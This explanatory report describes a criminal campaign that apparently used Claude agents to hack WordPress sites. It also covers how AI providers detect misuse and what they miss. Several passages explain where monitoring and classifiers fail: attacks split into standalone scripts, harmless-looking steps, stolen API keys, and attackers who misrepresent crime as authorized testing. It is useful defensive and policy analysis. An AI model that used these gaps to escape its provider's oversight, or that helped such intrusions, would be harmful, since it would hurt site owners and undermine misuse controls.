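Strong, unique passwords and a second login step, such as a code from a phone, would have stopped most password spraying. Attackers have many passwords to try. The botnet that SOCRadar investigated had collected more than 2.1 million administrator credentials. But a second login step on the owner's account does not protect against wp2shell, which lets attackers create their own account.

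Blocking plugin installation from the admin panel would have made it much harder for CyberXero to plant its web shells, regardless of how it gained access. The WordPress setting that does this also turns off automatic updates, so it suits only sites where a host or developer installs updates another way.

A firewall is a useful extra layer, but a new rule can arrive too late. Wordfence gave paying customers a rule against wp2shell on 17 July and scheduled it for free users on 16 August. With the free version, the bicycle shop would not have had the rule during the ten days it needed it.

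## What Anthropic can detect and stop

Anthropic had made no known public statement about CyberXero by early December 2026, and there was no sign that it had banned CyberXero's accounts or been in contact with SOCRadar. It may still have acted, because it doesn't announce every ban. For one study of how attackers use Claude, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, far more than the number of cases in its public reports.

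A ban would not necessarily have ended the campaign, because CyberXero could have carried on with scripts or another company's model.

It also isn't clear whose account CyberXero used. If CyberXero used a hacked developer's copy of Claude Code, as the novice in the OALABS case did, Anthropic would need to cancel the stolen login and warn the developer.

Anthropic's threat report of 10 September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberXero was active by July, but none of the report's cyber cases clearly matches it. The report is a selection of notable and novel cases, so Anthropic could have caught CyberXero and left it out.

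### Where a provider can act

A provider such as Anthropic has several chances to notice or stop an attack:

| Control | What it works from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The current conversation | Whether the user has permission to test a system |
| Classifiers, separate programs that flag or block dangerous requests | Requests and replies as they pass through | A harmless-looking step in a larger attack |
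| Monitoring of accounts | Many sessions over days or weeks | Work done outside Claude |
| Identity checks for stronger cyber abilities | An organization's application | What an approved user does later |
| Bans | Evidence from earlier sessions | Harm already done |
| Warnings to victims | Names and addresses that appear in sessions | Victims attacked without Claude |

Only refusals and classifiers are reliably fast enough to stop an attack in progress. In one case in the September report, an attacker started with a single stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An investigator who reads those sessions the next morning is too late to stop that attack, but can still protect later victims.

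Anthropic also uses probes, which check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. After studying the 832 accounts, it expanded its probes and updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk attackers. It concluded that these attackers now stand out more for how they organize AI agents into an operation than for their technical skill. CyberXero may be an example, if it used most of its 51 agents.

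How much Anthropic could have seen depends on how CyberXero divided the work between Claude and standalone scripts. Anthropic normally receives the result of each command a Claude Code agent runs. If Claude instead wrote a scanning script that ran by itself, Anthropic would have received the request for the script and perhaps a summary of the results, but not the 4,708 scans.

### Why security testing can look like crime

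Either a consultant hired by a shop or a thief might ask Claude to check whether the shop's Support Board plugin is vulnerable and whether an intruder could read the customer table. The difference is whether the shop agreed to the test. Claude usually can't verify that, so CyberXero's operator could misrepresent the work as authorized.

Kues's discovery of wp2shell with an OpenAI model is a real example of the same problem. The discovery led to a fix, and a control that blocked every request for a working attack would have blocked Kues's request too.

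An account's history can help distinguish a security consultant from an attacker. A consultant typically tests a few clients' systems and then explains how to fix them. An account used to break into hundreds of unrelated sites and leave web shells behind is much harder to explain as legitimate work. Account activity can also reveal who the attackers are. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates and found that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

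A provider needs to look for attacks directed by people as well as agents that work unattended. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in its September report. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who kept human approval in their AI workflows and targeted an estimated 62 organizations. If CyberXero used Claude in the Ukrainian campaign, its sessions may have looked more like these human-supervised operations than like a mass attack.

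Monitoring over weeks also requires the provider to keep data, which many companies don't want. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store a customer's text after processing it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such a system may have more difficulty recognizing an attack spread over many sessions.

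### Stolen access to Claude

Bans and identity checks work less well when an attacker uses someone else's access. Programs connect to Claude with an API key, a long code that works like a password, and criminals steal and resell these keys. The September report says a thief can sell a stolen key, use the AI at the victim's expense, and make an attack appear to come from the victim.

Some of this abuse went on for weeks. One criminal used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, and developed an attack with Claude on a previously undocumented WordPress flaw. The attack succeeded against at least four websites. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems and that the attackers did not break into its own systems.

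Companies should therefore protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their main systems. When repairing a hacked WordPress site, the owner should also replace any AI key stored there, for example in a chatbot plugin. An unexpected rise in the AI bill may be the first sign that someone has stolen a key.

### Warning victims

A provider that finds an attacker's sessions may learn about a break-in before the victim does. In a case involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, Anthropic banned accounts, informed the authorities, and also contacted victims.

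A warning could have helped the heating provider in Kharkiv, especially before CyberXero copied its customer records. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic saw any sign of the intrusion or contacted the company. The four Ukrainian organizations could ask Anthropic whether it has records of an attack on their systems, but it may have nothing to give them if the attacker copied the data without Claude.

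Anthropic can also get information from outside. It found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, who had been investigating the people involved. The session logs in CyberXero's folder could be a much more direct lead.

### The Russian espionage case

GTG-20006, Anthropic's name for a Russian espionage group it connects to Midnight Blizzard, used Claude at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group's AI agents also checked whether security products recognized its malware, and rebuilt it if they did. People stepped in mainly to adjust Claude Code's instructions.

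The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, though some appeared only in its planning or reconnaissance. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the development software for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

| | CyberXero | GTG-20006 |
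|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | None known | Probably the Russian state |
| Aim | Money, in SOCRadar's assessment | Intelligence about governments, armed forces and drone technology |
| Ukrainian targets | Energy companies and utilities | Government, military and diplomatic staff, and drone technology |
| Who discovered its use of Claude | SOCRadar, from an open directory | Anthropic, by investigating activity on its service |

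There is no evidence of a link between the two. Another group in the September report, GTG-50020, has more obvious similarities to CyberXero. It is Russian-speaking, wants money and used publicly available AI attack tools similar to PentAGI. But many other criminals fit that broad description, and GTG-50020's reported targets were hotel booking platforms, financial technology companies and AI companies.

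The GTG-20006 case shows that Anthropic can uncover a sophisticated operation through its own service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an earlier case, a Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company detected in September 2025. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful.

These successes don't show what share of attackers Anthropic catches, since attackers it never noticed can't appear in its reports. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the September report gives no overall figures on the scale of misuse. The public accounts of CyberXero, the novice and the card thief come from outsiders who obtained the attackers' files. Anthropic may have known about some of these attackers earlier, but the cases are a reason not to assume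 it notices every serious campaign.

### Fable, Mythos and the model CyberXero used

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered its most powerful models in two forms. Claude Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while Claude Mythos is for approved organizations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk cybersecurity requests and sends those users to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it described them as the same underlying model, so they differ mainly in their safeguards and who can use them.

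The public accounts don't name the model CyberXero used. The cyber cases in Anthropic's September report all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in those cases. The novice in the OALABS case used Opus 4.5. Based on these cases, the best guess is that CyberXero also used a Haiku, Sonnet or Opus model.

If CyberXero did use an Opus model, the restrictions on Mythos would have made no difference, and the safeguards on Opus and Anthropic's account monitoring would have mattered much more. The same applies to requests that Fable passes to Opus 4.8, because the result then depends on which requests Opus refuses.

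SOCRadar could probably identify the model CyberXero used from the session logs, since Claude Code normally records which model wrote each reply. Fable would be a more worrying answer for Anthropic, because it would mean a criminal got useful help from a model with some of Anthropic's strongest cyber safeguards.

The checks for organizations that want fewer restrictions are becoming more detailed. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is for security work that could otherwise look like an attack. Anthropic reviews applications itself and still blocks prohibited uses. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, an anonymous commentary by claudenews (2026), reports that Anthropic now has separate levels of access for defence, authorized attack testing and specialized work such as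 testing flight systems. It adds that organizations generally have to let Anthropic keep data to monitor for misuse.

### The argument for stricter controls

Stricter controls can be useful without stopping every criminal. In the September report, Anthropic argues that AI agents lower the cost of an attack but barely change the possible profit, which makes smaller targets worth attacking. More refusals, interruptions and bans would raise the cost again. An attacker who might earn only a few dollars from a small WordPress site could then decide not to bother.

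Criminals also seem to prefer models that companies control. Cisco Talos research covered by Axios found that hackers mostly used closed models, even though they could download others for free. If the free models were as good and as easy to use, more hackers would probably have switched already.

There is some evidence that restricting access can work. GTG-50020 wanted to get into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about 30 AI companies in around four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all failed. But it is easier to protect a model that few people can use than one open to the public.

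Stricter controls would probably be most useful on the older and cheaper models, since these appear in the known criminal cases. A second priority is activity against many live systems with different owners. Few ordinary programmers need an AI agent to break into strangers' websites, so restricting this would affect far fewer people than restricting all security questions.

### The argument that stricter controls would hurt defenders

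Even that narrower control would catch some honest users. A freelancer who looks after 20 WordPress sites for 20 different owners has good reason to check them all for wp2shell on the same afternoon. A large security company can apply to a special access program and has staff to handle the paperwork. The freelancer may not know that the program exists, and would lose time in the days when a new flaw is most dangerous.

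Axios observed in June that access rules also give AI companies considerable power over who can defend themselves with the best tools. A government order can end that access suddenly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that a White House directive issued a few days later, on 12 June, banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone, which frustrated customers in the security industry. A ban on foreign nationals would shut out the staff of a Ukrainian heating company as well as Russian criminals.

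The other objection is that criminals would move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. The attacker in the Gambit Security case already used DeepSeek as well as Claude, and by one account Kimi too. The makers of DeepSeek and Kimi both offer models for download. OALABS thought less restrictive models could probably have done the novice's work.

A takedown can achieve little once software is in circulation, as happened with an AI hacking tool called ARTEX. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, counted by IP address. About 90% of them first appeared after GitHub, the site where programmers share code, had removed the tool. This isn't a count of criminals, because some panels may belong to researchers or curious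 people, and one user can have several addresses. People can copy and share a downloaded language model in much the same way as a tool like ARTEX.

Criminals who switch to an open-weight model may still be monitored. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many criminals would have to rent it or pay a company to run the model for them. The provider could also monitor for misuse, but it may have less experience or interest in doing so than Anthropic.

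### Helping defenders directly

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's efforts to get its strongest cyber tools to more security teams. On 8 October, two days after SOCRadar's report, Anthropic (2026) launched a program that offers models, engineers and threat research to organizations protecting power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure. It isn't clear whether Ukrainian utilities can join. Anthropic also began offering free security scans to open-source projects, which could help the volunteers who maintain many WordPress plugins.

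Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that finding many flaws had not yet reduced the risk enough. CyberXero's global campaign illustrates this, since the flaws named in it already had fixes. A better scanner would not have protected those sites unless someone also installed the updates. For small site owners, a tool that safely installs and checks updates would probably help more than one that finds more flaws.
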